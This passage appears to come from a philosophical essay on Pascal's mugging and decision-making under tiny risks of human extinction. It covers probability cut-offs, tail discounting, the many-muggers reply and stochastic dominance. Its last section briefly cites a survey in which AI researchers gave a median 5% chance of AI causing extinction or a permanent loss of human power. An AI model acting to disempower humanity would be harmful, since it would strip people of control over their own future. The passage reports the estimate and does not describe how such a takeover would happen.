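Russell objected to arguments of this kind, and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a related argument, about ancient Egypt, against his objections. Even if Wilkinson is right, he doesn't show that L is 10^52. Fanaticism implies that a two-in-a-billion chance of some large enough finite loss outweighs a million deaths. But if L is eight billion, a two-in-a-billion chance of extinction has an expected loss of 16 lives, so a fanatic would not let a million people die to avoid that risk.

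### Ignoring very small probabilities

The simplest way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Monton defends this view, which Beckstead and Thomas trace to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. According to Wilkinson, Monton argues that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a very long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-quadrillion prize. Wilkinson replies that the state of the world depends on the choices of countless people, so long shots can succeed for the group. This reply doesn't fit extinction well, because a group that repeatedly takes small risks of extinction can't make up for its one loss with later gains. That is a reason to avoid such risks.

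Ignoring small probabilities would also help a defender of premise 1. Suppose a government ignores any probability below one in 100,000. Hold's one-in-a-million risk then counts as zero, while Launch's one-in-a-thousand risk still counts. Even if extinction is infinitely bad, Hold is permissible and Launch isn't, a verdict that background risk made impossible. But the government would also ignore every chance to reduce risks that are already below one in 100,000, including the risk from asteroids.

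Any particular cut-off is hard to justify, and a tiny change in an estimate can reverse the verdict, as it could with the threshold for well-grounded scenarios. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that some cut-off is reasonable because people can't calculate with perfect precision, so any rule of choice must allow a margin of error. Wilkinson replies that the rule about ignoring small probabilities would then need its own margin. If people may ignore anything below the cut-off, they may ignore anything below twice the cut-off, then three times, and eventually everything.

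Dividing a risk into parts can also bring each part below the cut-off. Launch has a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction. If that risk is spread evenly over a century, the chance of extinction on any particular day is only about one in 37 million. A government with a cut-off of one in 10 million could ignore each day's risk, and so ignore the whole risk.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a version that avoids this, called tail discounting. One ignores an outcome only if the total probability of outcomes at least that bad is below the cut-off, so all the days on which Launch might end humanity count together. But a government could still divide the risk among many decisions. Ten million projects that each added a one-in-a-billion risk would together create about a 1% chance of extinction, although each would be below a cut-off of one in 10 million. To prevent this, the government would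 have to apply the cut-off to its whole policy. Even then, many countries could each take a risk below the cut-off.

According to *Summary*, a forum post about one of Petra Kosonen's papers, she accepts that ignoring small probabilities protects people from the mugger, but argues that this doesn't remove the case for caring about the distant future. For extinction, her argument seems right whenever the total risk is well above the cut-off.

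### The many muggers

Hiller and Hasan think that Pascal can keep his wallet without ignoring probabilities just because they are small. In their dialogue, a stranger asks what might happen if Pascal refuses. Another visitor with magical powers might reward him for refusing. This is about as likely as the mugger keeping his promise, so the two possibilities cancel out. The mugger draws attention to one remote possibility and not to the others. Like the many-gods objection, this reply uses a rival possibility, but here the rewards are finite, so equal chances do cancel.

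They add that someone who could create quadrillions of happy days would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so the mugger's request for it is evidence that he has no such powers.

On this view, even a tiny risk counts unless an equal chance of the opposite outcome balances it. For example, the emissions from one car trip have a slight chance of making the world worse and an even slighter chance of making it better, so the driver should count the difference. Dividing a risk into tiny parts doesn't justify ignoring it either. The mugger points out that the chance of his attacking Pascal at any particular instant is negligible, but moving away makes the attack less likely at every instant, and nothing offsets this.

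Applied to extinction, the reply works well for everyday acts such as the trip for coffee, where there is no evidence that going out is riskier than staying at home. It does not excuse Launch, because there is evidence that Launch is a thousand times riskier than Hold. Hiller and Hasan say their reply covers tiny risks to future people only where those risks have equal counterparts.

The claim that the chances are exactly equal is hard to defend. Yudkowsky had already noted that if they did not cancel exactly, tiny differences would dominate the decision. If L is 10^52 and staying at home makes the loss less likely by 1 in 10^43, staying at home is worth a billion lives more than going out. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal, given what he knows, has no reason to give one side more weight. This is plausible for a mugger with magic powers, but less so for a railway or a vaccine, because people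 usually have some evidence about those, however weak.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Christian Tarsney would deal with small probabilities by judging gambles by stochastic dominance, rather than by using a cut-off or expected value. Without any other uncertainty, this principle does not settle most risky choices, including the choice between Hold and Launch. Hold has the better chance of avoiding extinction and Launch has the better chance of gaining one unit, so neither dominates.

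Uncertainty about the rest of the universe changes this. Nobody knows how much value exists on other planets, and if we care about total value, that unknown amount is part of every outcome. Launch's extra unit slightly raises the chance of reaching any given total, while its added risk lowers that chance. If the uncertainty is wide enough and has fat tails, the risk lowers the chance by more than the extra unit raises it for every total, so Hold dominates Launch.

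Wilkinson gives a condition for one fat-tailed curve, the Cauchy distribution. If the certain benefit is v and the probability of the enormous outcome is p, a width of at least v/p is enough for the method to work, provided the enormous outcome is large enough. For Hold and Launch, with a benefit of one life and an added risk of about one in a thousand, that width is about a thousand lives. For a risk of one in a billion, it is a billion lives. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney thinks the number of inhabited planets is uncertain enough for the method to work at odds of one in a billion, and probably at much longer odds.

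A government that rejects expected value may therefore still have to avoid quite small risks of extinction. If the probability is low enough, neither option dominates, and the government may choose either. How low it must be depends on what the government believes about life elsewhere, not on a chosen cut-off. But the method doesn't work for someone who counts only the difference an act makes, as Sandberg and Manheim do, because that approach ignores the value on other planets.

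### Risks that are not tiny

Someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely doesn't need any of this reasoning. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer to one question was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 400 million, not counting future lives. In Jones's model, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a one-time risk of 5% is slightly too high to accept for 10% growth.

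People sometimes call concern about extinction risk a Pascal's mugging because the stakes are so high. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* treats this as a misuse of the term, which applies only when the probability is also very small. A single donor or researcher may change the risk only slightly, but one voter also has little chance of deciding an election, and few people think voting is a Pascal's mugging.
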